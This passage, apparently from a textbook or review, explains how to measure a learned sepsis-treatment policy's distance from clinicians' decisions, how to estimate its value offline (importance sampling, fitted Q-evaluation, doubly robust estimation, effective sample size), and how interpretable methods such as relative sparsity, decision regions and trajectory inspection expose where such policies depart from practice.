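A threshold of 0.3, a penalty weight of 0.1 and a choice among eight samples are on different scales, so to compare the resulting policies, researchers have to measure how far each one ended up from clinicians' decisions. They also have to estimate each policy's value, and that estimate becomes less reliable as the distance grows.

### Distance at a single decision

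The simplest measure is agreement, the share of recorded decisions in which the policy's first choice is the treatment clinicians gave. KL divergence compares all the probabilities the policy and the reference policy assign to treatments. Researchers also measure the difference in dose and the share of the policy's choices that have little support in the records. The table applies these measures to policies from the four-dose example, with doses numbered 0 to 3. A dose counts as poorly supported if clinicians gave it in fewer than 5 percent of decisions, and only the high dose meets this criterion.

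| Policy | Agreement | KL from clone | Rise in average dose level | Poorly supported choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 50% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 4% |
| Low dose for everyone | 30% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Best of 8 | 18% | 1.07 | 1.18 | 15% |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 2% | 1.3 | 1.42 | 47% |

The first two policies agree with clinicians equally often, although the second gives the high dose twice as often as the first. The highest achievable agreement is also well below 100 percent, because clinicians' decisions vary. Here, 45 percent would be close to that maximum, so a policy's agreement should be reported alongside the clone's.

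KL divergence is similar for the last three policies, but the share of poorly supported choices ranges from zero to 47 percent. That share depends on where researchers set the cut-off, and a dose that clinicians gave 4 percent of the time counts the same as one they never gave.

Dose differences can cancel out when averaged, if the policy raises the dose for half the patients and lowers it for the rest, so averaging absolute differences is safer. Dose levels are also unevenly spaced. In the AI Clinician's grid, moving from fluid level 0 to 1 adds at most 50 mL, while moving from level 3 to 4 can add several hundred.

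These measures can differ on which of two policies is closer to clinicians. In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, Geo-IQL had a slightly lower KL divergence than implicit Q-learning and matched clinicians more often in the last few steps of a stay (86 percent against 75). But it matched them less often overall, and its doses were further from theirs (0.572 against 0.496 for vasopressors, and 0.046 against 0.020 for fluids). A paper that reported only one measure could present either policy as more cautious.

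Comparing the overall spread of doses is weaker still, because a policy could swap the treatments of mild and severe cases without changing the spread. In *ClinSDT*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a sepsis policy that receives both the patient's measurements and a language model's encoding of the patient's condition. The spread of its actions was almost identical to clinicians' (0.937 and 0.938), which they took as a sign that it had not broadly redistributed treatment, but its first choice matched the clinicians' in only 47 percent of decisions.

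### Departures that an average hides

Wu and colleagues also broke their measures down by initial severity:

| Severity | Decisions | Agreement | Outside the data | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,362 | 45.8% | 4.87% | 0.662 |
| Medium | 18,646 | 48.3% | 4.93% | 0.712 |
| Low | 1,914 | 39.9% | 5.17% | 0.883 |

The policy departed most from clinicians in the least severe cases, which make up 7 percent of decisions. Doubling the divergence in that group would have raised the overall average by only 0.06.

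The average for a severity group can hide large departures in individual decisions, so researchers should also report the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles and the maximum within each group. They should count the patients affected as well as the decisions. If a policy departs sharply in a random 1 percent of windows, about 10 percent of patients with ten-window stays will have at least one sharp departure.

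### The states a policy leads to

The measures so far compare choices in states that occurred under clinicians, but a policy also changes which states occur. Suppose clinicians start a vasopressor in 2 percent of windows, the policy starts it in 5 percent, and nobody stops it once started. The divergence at each such decision is only 0.016 nats, but after 18 windows 60 percent of patients are on the drug under the policy and 30 percent under clinicians.

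The divergence between whole trajectories accounts for this. The factors for how patients respond to treatment are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trajectories}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\hat\mu(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

The average is over the states the *new* policy reaches. In the example it is about 0.2 nats, twelve times the figure for one decision.

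Nobody has records that contain the states the policy would create in the right proportions. Researchers can let the clone and the policy treat the same simulated patients, then compare how often each leads to low blood pressure, fluid overload or prolonged vasopressor use. The simulator is least reliable in states that clinicians seldom produced, so a large difference is also a reason to doubt the policy's estimated value. Zhao distinguishes this problem from ordinary generalisation, since a model can remain accurate in a new hospital and still fail on states that its own recommendations create.

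### Estimating value by reweighting patients

*Importance sampling* estimates a policy's value by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have done. A patient's weight is the product of the importance weights at each decision:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\hat\mu(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

The plain estimate divides the weighted returns by the number of patients, $n$. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights instead:

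$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i R_i, \qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Plain importance sampling is correct on average if the clinicians' probabilities are right and the clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy might choose. It can still give absurd answers, as it does here for a policy that gives everyone the medium dose. In the 100 example records, 18 patients received that dose and 14 of them survived. The clone gives that dose a probability of 0.08, so each of the 18 has a weight of 12.5, and the plain estimate of survival is 14 × 12.5 / 100, or 175 percent. Weighted importance sampling gives 14/18, or 78 percent, because the clone's error affects all 18 weights equally and cancels.

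The weighted version is slightly biased in small samples, but it varies less and always stays within the range of the observed returns. A stepwise variant multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, which removes noise from later decisions but doesn't help when the only reward is for survival at the end. In their calibration study, Raghu and colleagues normalised the weights separately for stays of each length, because the weights for longer stays are products of more ratios.

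### Estimating value with a model

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids weights by training a model of the policy's returns. It starts with an arbitrary $\hat Q$ and repeatedly refits it to the target

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

This is the Q-learning target with the maximum replaced by an average over the policy's choices. Once the fit converges, the policy's estimated value is the average of $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_0)\hat Q(s_0,a)$ over patients' first states. Every patient contributes to the model, which makes the estimates stable, but the model has to extrapolate wherever the policy prefers treatments that clinicians rarely gave.

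The calibration study shows how this error can grow with distance. Raghu and colleagues evaluated the policy behind a random half of their patients, which was about 0.09 in total variation from the policy behind the other half. A return model alone had a mean squared error of 0.177, compared with 2.48 for importance weights with the nearest-neighbour clone. When the evaluated patients had never received vasopressors, the distance was about 0.29. The model's error rose to 3.87, compared with 2.04 for the weights.

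*Doubly robust estimation* starts from the model's prediction and uses weights to correct it. Pei and colleagues use a version in which $\tilde w_{i,t}$ is the patient's weight up to step $t$, divided by the total for all patients:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat V(s_{i,0}) + \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i \tilde w_{i,t}\Bigl[r_{i,t} + \gamma \hat V(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\Bigr]$$

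The bracket measures how much better a step turned out than the model predicted. If the model is right, the brackets average to zero and errors in the weights have little effect on the estimate. If the weights are right and there are enough patients, the correction removes the model's error.

With too few patients, the correction can make a good model's estimate worse. Suppose the policy gives everyone the high dose and the model correctly predicts 60 percent survival. Only two recorded patients received that dose, and both survived. They carry all the weight, and each outcome was 40 percentage points above the prediction, so the correction raises the estimate to 100 percent.

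### Why distance destroys evidence

The *effective sample size* measures how many patients an estimate really depends on:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single patient has all the weight.

If a policy always makes one fixed choice in each state, a patient's weight is zero when any of the clinicians' decisions differs from the policy's choice. Consider 10,000 patients with ten decisions each. If clinicians make the policy's choice 60 percent of the time at each decision, about 60 patients ($10{,}000 \times 0.6^{10}$) match throughout. If they make it 30 percent of the time, the expected number is 0.06, so there would probably be no patients to learn from. Halving the agreement at each decision cuts the expected number of matching patients about a thousandfold.

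Policies that vary their choices keep more patients, but distance still compounds. In a large sample with $T$ similar, independent decisions, the effective share of patients is approximately

$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}{n} \approx \frac{1}{(1+\chi^2)^T}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the Pearson divergence between the two policies at one decision. It is 0.045 for the four-dose policy with $\beta = 0.5$, so 96 percent of patients remain after one decision and 77 percent after six. Choosing the best of eight leaves 26 percent after one decision and fewer than one patient in 3,000 after six.

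A large effective sample size does not guarantee that the records cover the policy's choices. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the high dose to 47 percent of patients, and the 100 example records have an effective sample size of only 11 because two high-dose patients have such large weights. If those two patients are deleted, the effective sample size rises to 56, although the records then contain no evidence about almost half of the policy's choices. The average weight should be close to 1, so its fall to 0.71 here is a warning. Researchers should check the average weight alongside the share of poorly supported choices.

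### Common treatments against reinforcement learning

In 2025, Matsson and colleagues compared simple policies built from clinicians' most common treatments with policies from reinforcement learning. They used data on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis from a US registry and on the first 24 hours of sepsis in 11,482 patients from MIMIC-III. Clinicians typically made four decisions for each arthritis patient, choosing among eight classes of treatment. For each sepsis patient, they made six decisions, choosing among the usual 25 treatment combinations.

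The researchers held out half the arthritis patients and a fifth of the sepsis patients for testing. They repeated the procedure, from fitting the clone to evaluating the policies, on 50 random splits. For arthritis, the reward at each visit was 10 minus a disease-activity index, so zero corresponds to the boundary between low and moderate activity. For sepsis, the reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death.

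The simple policies choose among the $k$ most common treatments, either in the clone's proportions or by the best average outcome. The comparison also includes four kinds of Q-learning and a policy that recommends treatments at random. For sepsis, the learned and random policies kept a 1 percent probability on every action, so that one mismatch would not reduce a patient's weight to zero. The values come from weighted importance sampling, and the brackets show the range of the middle half of the 50 estimates.

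| Policy | Arthritis value | Effective sample | Sepsis value | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 (−1.2 to −1.0) | 779 | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 406 | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64 |
| Two most common | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) | 566 | 74.6 (72.0 to 79.4) | 278 |
| Three most common | −0.5 (−0.6 to −0.2) | 639 | 75.1 (73.7 to 76.6) | 629 |
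| Best outcome among two | 1.2 (0.1 to 2.7) | 19 | 80.7 (75.7 to 93.9) | 16 |
| Best outcome among three | 3.2 (0.8 to 4.1) | 17 | 85.3 (68.5 to 95.5) | 6.9 |
| Q-learning on clustered states | 0.0 (−4.2 to 3.7) | 3.0 | 86.0 (80.3 to 92.3) | 14 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 (−4.3 to 3.0) | 5.3 | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 1.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 (−4.6 to 0.4) | 7.3 | 83.0 (76.3 to 88.2) | 19 |
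| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 (−5.3 to 1.2) | 5.7 | 67.3 (34.4 to 85.2) | 6.5 |
| Random | 1.7 (−4.8 to 5.1) | 1.3 | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.6 |

The random policy has the highest estimate for sepsis, 97.9, but its effective sample size is 1.6, so the estimate in most splits depends on one or two patients. If one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to 100 when that patient survived and close to −100 otherwise. Since 86 percent of the patients survived, most splits give a value near 100. The 97.9 therefore can't be taken literally, which would mean that choosing doses at random cuts mortality from 14 percent to 1 percent. A policy can get the highest estimate because it differs so much from clinicians' decisions that hardly any patient's treatment resembles it.

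(The paper calls these figures averages, but they appear to be medians. If a quarter of the random policy's estimates are below 59.7 and none exceeds 100, the average cannot be above 90.)

The same problem affects the learned policies. Deep Q-learning's 89.3 has an effective sample size of 1.7, barely different from the random policy's. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which excludes rare treatments, has an effective sample size of only 19. The restriction limits each choice to familiar treatments, but within six decisions, a policy that always picks one permitted treatment will still have differed at least once from the treatment most patients received.

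The simple policies do much better. In arthritis, always giving the most common treatment keeps about half the patients, because people usually stay on the same drug. Its estimates are well separated from the clinicians' value, and the gain of 1.8 corresponds to a fall in average disease activity from 11.1 to 9.3. In sepsis, the same rule keeps fewer than 3 percent of patients, but allowing the three most common treatments raises the effective sample size from 64 to 629.

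A test set of 629 patients still leaves considerable uncertainty. At a mortality of about 12 percent, returns of ±100 have a standard deviation of about 66, so the standard error in one test set is 2.6 (66/√629), compared with a gain over clinicians of 3.5. Repeating the split uses more of the data than a single test set but adds no new patients, and the range covering the middle half of the estimates is much narrower than a 95 percent interval.

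Matsson and colleagues also evaluated policies that switch arthritis patients' treatment more often than clinicians do, adding up to 0.5 to the probability of a switch. Estimated disease activity fell for most values of $k$, but the estimates became much more variable as the added probability grew.

### Evaluation in recent papers

Low effective sample sizes remain common. Pei and colleagues' constrained policy had an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500, and they cite another intensive-care study with 3.3 out of 2,531. They report both doubly robust and fitted Q-evaluation estimates, which is useful because the two methods fail in different ways. For a random policy, the doubly robust estimate was −1.50, which is outside the scale of −1 to 1, and fitted Q-evaluation gave +0.40. Fitted Q-evaluation also scored a policy that took its values from a neural network above clinicians (+0.65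 against +0.57), while the doubly robust estimate put it below them (−0.52 against +0.67).

Bootstrap intervals do not fix this. They are computed by resampling patients with replacement and recalculating the estimate each time. One patient had 99 percent of the weight in the random policy's estimate, and about 37 percent of resamples leave out any given patient, so the interval mostly reflects whether that patient was drawn. It also cannot account for the results of treatments missing from the records.

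Zhao recommends reporting results from several estimators, along with effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. Zhao treats agreement between estimators as only a diagnostic, because the estimators share assumptions. The 2025 comparison suggests adding a random policy to the baselines. If the random policy scores well, the evaluation cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones.

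Wu and colleagues avoid weights by running each policy on simulated patients for ten steps and adding up the predicted improvement in a severity score. On MIMIC-III, the predicted improvement was 8.75 points for their policy and 2.94 for the best alternative. But each method has its own simulator, which continues to train alongside the policy, so the difference may come from the policy, the simulator or both, as they acknowledge. Running all the finished policies in one separately trained simulator would remove that ambiguity.

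### Mortality among patients treated as the policy advises

When papers plot mortality against distance from a policy's recommended doses, mortality is often lowest where the distance is zero. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern even when the recommended doses were random. A harmful policy, such as a hypothetical one that gives nobody a vasopressor, can also produce it.

| Patients | Treatment received | Number | Deaths |
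|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | None | 180 | 9 |
| Mild | Vasopressor | 20 | 1 |
| Severe | None | 40 | 20 |
| Severe | Vasopressor | 160 | 64 |

The policy advises against giving a vasopressor to any of the 400 patients. Of the 220 who received none, 13 percent died, compared with 36 percent of the 180 who received one. The policy looks good in this comparison because most of the patients treated as it advises were only mildly ill. The drug doesn't change mortality in mild cases, but it reduces mortality from 50 to 40 percent in severe ones. If the patients within each severity group are otherwise alike, following the policy for all 400 would raise deaths from 94 to 110.

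Researchers can try to correct for severity by regression, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* does for policies trained on different rewards. For each patient, the paper averages the distance between recommended and actual dose levels over the stay, then estimates how that distance relates to outcomes after adjusting for age, illness scores, lactate and other measurements at the start of the stay. In MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital as MIMIC-III, the odds of death were about 62 percent higher for each standard deviation of distance from the paper's own policy. Distance from a random policy had no clear relation to death, which the paper presents as evidence that its result is not an artefact.

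The random policy's other results undermine that reassurance. In the same data, patients treated *less* like the random policy had 0.21 more days free of organ support for each standard deviation of distance, and their shock resolved about four hours sooner. In a second database, from Amsterdam, patients treated less like the random policy had 27 percent higher odds of death (95 percent interval, 13 to 45 percent). That coefficient was nearly half as large as the one for the paper's own policy, although a random policy contains no medical knowledge.

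Simple arithmetic can explain such patterns. If a policy picks levels 0 to 4 at random, its average distance from the level a patient received is 2.0 for level 0 or level 4 and 1.2 for level 2. Distance from a random policy is therefore largest for patients on no treatment or on the maximum, and those patients differ in how ill they are. Adjusting for measurements at the start cannot fully correct this, because a patient who deteriorates on the second day will receive larger doses and is also more likely to die.

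The paper states that its regressions show association, not causation. It uses them because policies trained on different rewards have values on different scales. But off-policy evaluation could have scored every policy on survival, whatever reward it was trained on.

### Drawing the trade-off curve

If a study reports only one policy and one estimate, readers can't judge whether staying slightly closer to the clone would have given much better evidence. A trade-off curve lets them judge this by showing several strengths of the same constraint. The table does this for the four-dose penalty, assuming that 1,000 patients each face the decision six times and that clinicians follow the clone's probabilities. The last column is the 95 percent margin of error for estimated mortality when about 15 percent of patients die.

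| $\beta$ | KL per decision | Estimated value per decision | Effective sample size | Margin for mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No departure | 0 | 0.555 | 1,000 | ±2.2 points |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.563 | 948 | ±2.3 points |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.573 | 766 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.590 | 366 | ±3.7 points |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.619 | 43 | ±11 points |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.765 | about 1 | no usable estimate |

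The evidence disappears quickly between 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy with the highest estimated value has almost none.

The earlier procedure for choosing a penalty weight works for any constraint once it includes limits on the evidence and a rule for choosing:

1. Before looking at any outcomes in the evaluation data, write down the constraint strengths, the estimators, the limits on distance and effective sample size, and the rule for choosing.
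2. Train a policy at each strength. Add the clone, a policy of the most common treatments and a random policy for comparison.
3. On patients not used in training, measure each policy's distance by severity, its share of poorly supported choices, its effective sample size and its largest single weight.
4. Discard every policy that breaks a limit. This step uses states and treatments but no outcomes, so lucky survivors cannot influence it.
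5. Estimate the value of the remaining policies with at least two methods, and give an interval for the difference from clinicians.
6. Choose the policy whose interval has the highest lower end. If that lower end is not above zero, keep current practice.
7. Estimate the chosen policy's value once more on patients who played no part in the choice.

The lower end of the interval is a better criterion than the estimate itself because it penalises policies with little evidence behind them.

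Pei and colleagues carried out something close to the first four steps at their second hospital, where their blend of each policy $q$ with the local clinician model was

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \hat\mu(a \mid s) + \lambda\bigl[q(a \mid s) - \hat\mu(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

They tried nine values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. At every time step, the effective sample size had to be at least 10 and at least 10 percent of the number of validation patients, and normally no patient could have more than 10 percent of the weight. They kept the largest $\lambda$ at which all their main policies met these requirements, and did not use outcomes to choose it.

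The blending made evaluation possible, but it also removed most of the difference between the policies and the clinicians. After blending, even the random policy had the same doubly robust value as the clinicians, 0.330, with an interval for the difference of −0.063 to 0.060. If a policy has to stay this close to the clinicians' decisions before it can be evaluated from the records, the records may not be enough to distinguish a good policy from a random one.

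The sepsis figures from the 2025 comparison show how the rule for choosing would work. With a minimum effective sample size of 10 percent, or 230 patients, only the policies of the two and three most common treatments qualify, which excludes every policy from reinforcement learning. In a single test set, the three-treatment policy has an approximate 95 percent interval of 70 to 80, and the two-treatment policy's starts at about 67. The rule would pick the three-treatment policy for its higher lower bound, then reject it because 70 is below the clinicians' 71.6. If the gain of 3.5 is real, confirming it would require a test set of about 5,000 patients instead of 2,297, even if the clinicians' value were known exactly.

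## Whether closeness to clinicians makes the policy interpretable

In the 2018 two-step paper, Raghu and colleagues said that a policy should not differ much from the clinicians' policy "for interpretability reasons". They did not define interpretability. It could mean that a recommendation looks familiar to a doctor, that a reader can see where the policy differs from practice and by how much, or that a reader can understand the reasons for a difference.

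### Familiarity, differences and reasons

A policy that stays close to clinicians' decisions will, almost by definition, recommend familiar treatments. In the four-dose example, the penalised policy with $\beta = 0.5$ need change the treatment of only 7 patients in 100. But a doctor can't tell from a familiar recommendation whether the policy has departed from practice. This policy gives the medium dose to 11 patients in 100 and the clone gives it to 8, so most of the medium doses would have been given anyway, and the doctor can't tell which ones would not.

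Closeness also makes it easier for a reader to see how the learned policy differs from the clone, because large departures are rarer. Researchers can find these departures by comparing the two policies' probabilities in every recorded state. But a KL penalty does not limit the number of states where the policies differ. Its solution multiplies the clone's probability for each dose by $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$, so the policies differ in every state where the doses have different estimated values. An average divergence of 0.02 nats could come from a small shift in every state or from giving everyone the low dose in one state out of 60, and the second policy is much easier to describe.

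Keeping a policy close to the clone does not show why it makes its decisions if both are neural networks, as they were in the 2018 procedure. Comparing the networks' roughly 18,500 weights does not help, because no single weight stands for lactate or blood pressure. Even a policy identical to the clone, with a divergence of zero, would leave its decisions unexplained, because the clone predicts clinicians' choices without giving reasons for them.

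### Starting from a readable clone

One solution is to make the clone itself readable. Matsson and colleagues do this with decision trees, and the policies they derive use the same patient groups as the trees. In one tree from their arthritis data, a large group of patients has a probability of changing treatment that is mostly below 7 percent. In another, patients who leave a conventional drug usually move to a combination that includes a TNF inhibitor, which blocks an inflammatory protein. A policy that picks the most common treatment in each group turns these patterns into rules that a rheumatologist can compare with guidelines.

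When the policy also uses outcomes, the reader can see the figures behind its choice. Suppose the state in the four-dose example is one group in such a tree. Of the two most common options, the policy picks the low dose because 25 of 30 patients survived on it, compared with 40 of 50 without a vasopressor. A doctor can follow that reasoning and object that the difference of 3 percentage points is small relative to its standard error of about 9. The tree also does not show why patients on the low dose did slightly better, which may have been for reasons unrelated to the drug.

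### Changing only a few coefficients

Matsson and colleagues consider linear models less suitable because they do not sort patients into groups. But a linear model has one coefficient per measurement, and researchers can limit how many of these change. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2022), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, proposed this because a KL limit leaves the difference between two policies a black box. Their policies are logistic regressions that decide whether to give a vasopressor:

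$$\pi_\theta(\text{vasopressor} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^{\top} s}}$$

They first fit the clinicians' coefficients, $\varphi$, to the records. They then choose the new coefficients, $\theta$, to maximise

$$V(\theta) - \lambda \sum_k |\theta_k - \varphi_k|$$

where $V(\theta)$ is the policy's estimated value. The absolute value keeps most coefficients exactly where they were. Suppose moving one coefficient raises the estimated value by 0.3 per unit. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the move costs more than it gains, so the coefficient stays at the clinicians' value. A squared penalty costs almost nothing for a tiny move, so nearly every coefficient would shift a little and the reader would have to consider all of them.

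Counting the changed coefficients would not work. The policy with the highest estimated value makes one fixed choice in each state, and a logistic regression can do that only with infinitely large coefficients. An unpenalised coefficient would therefore grow until the other measurements no longer mattered.

Weisenthal and colleagues tested the method on about 4,700 patients from MIMIC-III whose mean blood pressure had fallen below 60 mmHg. Fifteen minutes after the drop, the policy decides whether to give a vasopressor for the next fifteen minutes, and the reward is the blood pressure at the end of that period. They looked for a policy whose value was at least two standard errors above that of the clinicians' policy and that differed from it in about one of nine coefficients. Only the coefficient for blood pressure changed, and the estimated final pressure rose from 57.46 to 59.89 mmHg.

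The change is odd. Clinicians were more likely to treat patients with lower blood pressure, as one would expect, but the new coefficient was close to zero and slightly positive, so how low a patient's blood pressure is has almost no effect on whether the new policy recommends raising it. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest that final blood pressure is too simple a reward, or that the records may not separate patients with sepsis from those who are bleeding, who may respond differently to the drug. A doctor could raise the same doubts after reading that one coefficient, whereas the same flaw in a neural network might have gone unnoticed.

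In a follow-up, Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2023), in *Inference for relative sparsity*, extended the method to two successive decisions and added confidence intervals. An interval requires finite coefficients, so they added a KL penalty, in the reversed order that averages over clinicians' choices:

$$V(\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - \lambda \sum_k w_k |\theta_k - \varphi_k|$$

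The KL term keeps the policy close to the cloned one, and the last term selects which coefficients may differ. The weight $w_k$ is small for a coefficient that moves far under the KL penalty alone, so the last term mainly restrains coefficients that would move little under that penalty. Weisenthal and colleagues used half of the patients to select the coefficients and the other 2,352 to estimate them. A positive coefficient means a vasopressor becomes more likely as the measurement rises.

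| Measurement | Clinicians (95% interval) | New policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure | −0.070 (−0.159 to 0.019) | 0.132 (−0.136 to 0.400) |
| Heart rate | 0.052 (−0.069 to 0.173) | unchanged |
| Urine output | −0.300 (−0.478 to −0.122) | unchanged |
| Lactate | 0.426 (0.307 to 0.546) | unchanged |
| Consciousness (Glasgow scale) | −0.585 (−0.679 to −0.490) | unchanged |
| Creatinine | 0.186 (0.080 to 0.293) | unchanged |
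| Inspired oxygen | 0.118 (−0.004 to 0.241) | unchanged |
| Bilirubin | 0.033 (−0.065 to 0.131) | unchanged |
| Platelets | −0.055 (−0.176 to 0.065) | unchanged |

This comparison of the two policies could hardly be easier to read, and it weakens the case for the new policy. The interval for the changed coefficient contains the clinicians' value of −0.070, so the data do not clearly support changing it.

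A short explanation can also be wrong. In the 2022 paper's 500 simulated data sets, two of nine measurements affected the outcome. The method picked the more important one 97 percent of the time and the other 27 percent of the time, but it picked each of the seven irrelevant ones 10 to 12 percent of the time.

Relative sparsity limits how many coefficients differ between the learned policy and the clone, but even one difference can affect most patients. A new coefficient for blood pressure, for example, changes the probability of treatment for nearly everyone. The clone's coefficients must also be interpretable. Changing 5 of the 18,500 weights in a neural network would be just as sparse, but nobody could interpret the change.

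### Two policies side by side

Researchers can instead limit the situations in which the policy may differ from clinicians' decisions. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for clusters of similar patients whom clinicians had treated differently. They used 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and considered four options: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. They obtained 19 "decision regions" from 102,844 hourly time points. In each region, at least two treatments had each been given to more than ten patients. The learned policy chooses only in these regions and follows usual practice everywhere else.

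There are so few regions that one figure can show the clinicians' probabilities beside those of three learned policies, each trained on a different reward. A second figure gives the average measurements in each region. The restriction also keeps the policies easy to evaluate, with effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

Inspection turned up both plausible and doubtful recommendations:

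- In region 2, blood pressure was only slightly low and most other measurements were unremarkable. Clinicians tended to give vasopressors, with or without fluids, but two of the learned policies advised no treatment. Zhang and colleagues thought this might be reasonable.
- In regions 6 and 7, the learned policies tended to recommend both fluids and vasopressors. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of both and needed extra oxygen, so clinicians may have held back to keep fluid out of the lungs.
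- In regions 17 and 18, which had the most severe hypotension, two learned policies advised no treatment while clinicians were divided. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were likely to do badly whatever anyone gave them.

The last of these resembles the minimal treatment that Gottesman and colleagues' policies recommended for the sickest patients. Here a doctor can find it in a figure with 19 rows. Clinicians' comments on earlier versions also led Zhang and colleagues to add measurements and focus on patients with a mean pressure below 65 mmHg.

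The display fully shows how the policy differs from clinicians' decisions but only partly explains why. A reader can see what tended to happen after each treatment in a region, but not whether the treatment caused it. The display also leaves out doses, and showing them in a grid of 25 combinations would make it harder to read.

### Inspecting the courses that differ most

When a policy differs from practice in too many states to display, researchers can examine the most extreme cases. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, did this for a replication of the AI Clinician with 20,090 admissions. They picked states where the policy recommended a much more aggressive treatment than usual, which clinicians chose at most 1 percent of the time. They also picked patients for whom the model predicted a much better outcome than they actually had. For each case, they simulated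 five courses of treatment under the policy and read them alongside the patient's medical notes.

One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Staff had nearly stopped her fluids and vasopressors, and they later gave her drugs to remove excess fluid. The policy would have restarted fluids and vasopressors at substantial doses. Another patient died of lung cancer and pneumonia. Fluids and vasopressors don't treat tumours, yet he was alive after 90 days in all five simulations.

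Ji and colleagues then checked whether such problems were common. In the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment, that treatment had an average of 6.4 recorded cases, compared with 154.5 for the usual one. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of those states, but the policy recommended one in 87. The simulations were also implausible. In 53 percent of those that ended with the patient surviving and leaving intensive care, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 5 percent in the records. The study had cut off long stays after 20 windows and counted the cutoff as the end of the stay, which led the model to predict early discharge.

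Keeping the policy close to clinicians would fix some of these problems. A threshold of 1 percent would have excluded the treatment proposed for the bypass patient, which clinicians gave 6 times out of 632, but it would not have corrected the model's prediction that patients go home while on vasopressors. The two-step procedure already includes a model of the patient, so researchers can simulate the clone and the improved policy from the same starting state and show clinicians the pairs of trajectories that diverge most.

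### Explanations written after the choice

R-LLMC, the system in which a language model proposes eight doses and a value model picks one, also produces a written rationale. A separate model writes it after the system has chosen the dose, so the rationale cannot change the dose. This model receives the dose and up to four windows of the patient's measurements, but not the values that led to the choice. Pei and colleagues do not present the rationale as an account of how the system chose.

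They checked whether the text matched the measurements in 1,000 test decisions, counting a theme such as shock only if the rationale named it and cited an abnormal value. Mentions of shock became more frequent as lactate rose, and mentions of kidney problems as creatinine rose. The cited values are useful because a doctor can compare them with the record. But the model learned from explanations that another model had generated for doses clinicians gave. Because this trained it to justify a given dose, it may justify a bad one just as fluently. Researchers could test this by asking it to justify a dose that the system had rejected.

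Pei and colleagues give an example in which the system continues a high volume of fluid even though the patient's blood pressure is stable, lactate is normal and a lot of fluid has already accumulated. An imagined reviewer notices and lowers the fluid from level 4 to level 1. The example demonstrates the display, which they did not test with clinicians.

A more faithful explanation would list the eight sampled doses with their estimated values, since the selection rule uses those values directly. It would explain exactly how the dose was selected from the eight, but not why the neural networks gave one dose a higher value than another.

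### How physicians use the advice

All these methods assume that doctors examine what they are shown. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how doctors use such information. The advice came from a system that finds the 100 most similar past cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. On the records of 6,928 patients, the system's recommendations had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' decisions overall, but not in some kinds of complex case.

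The experiment used six such cases and 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician decided on four to six of the cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatment plans. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one type of advice and withheld the advice for one case to measure unaided decisions. Five specialists had rated every plan beforehand without seeing the advice. The table gives the share of decisions that earned the top rating.

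| Advice | Physicians' decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself and clearly better than those who saw options to avoid. Their advantage over unaided decisions could be due to chance ($p = 0.077$), and no other type of advice produced a statistically clear improvement either.

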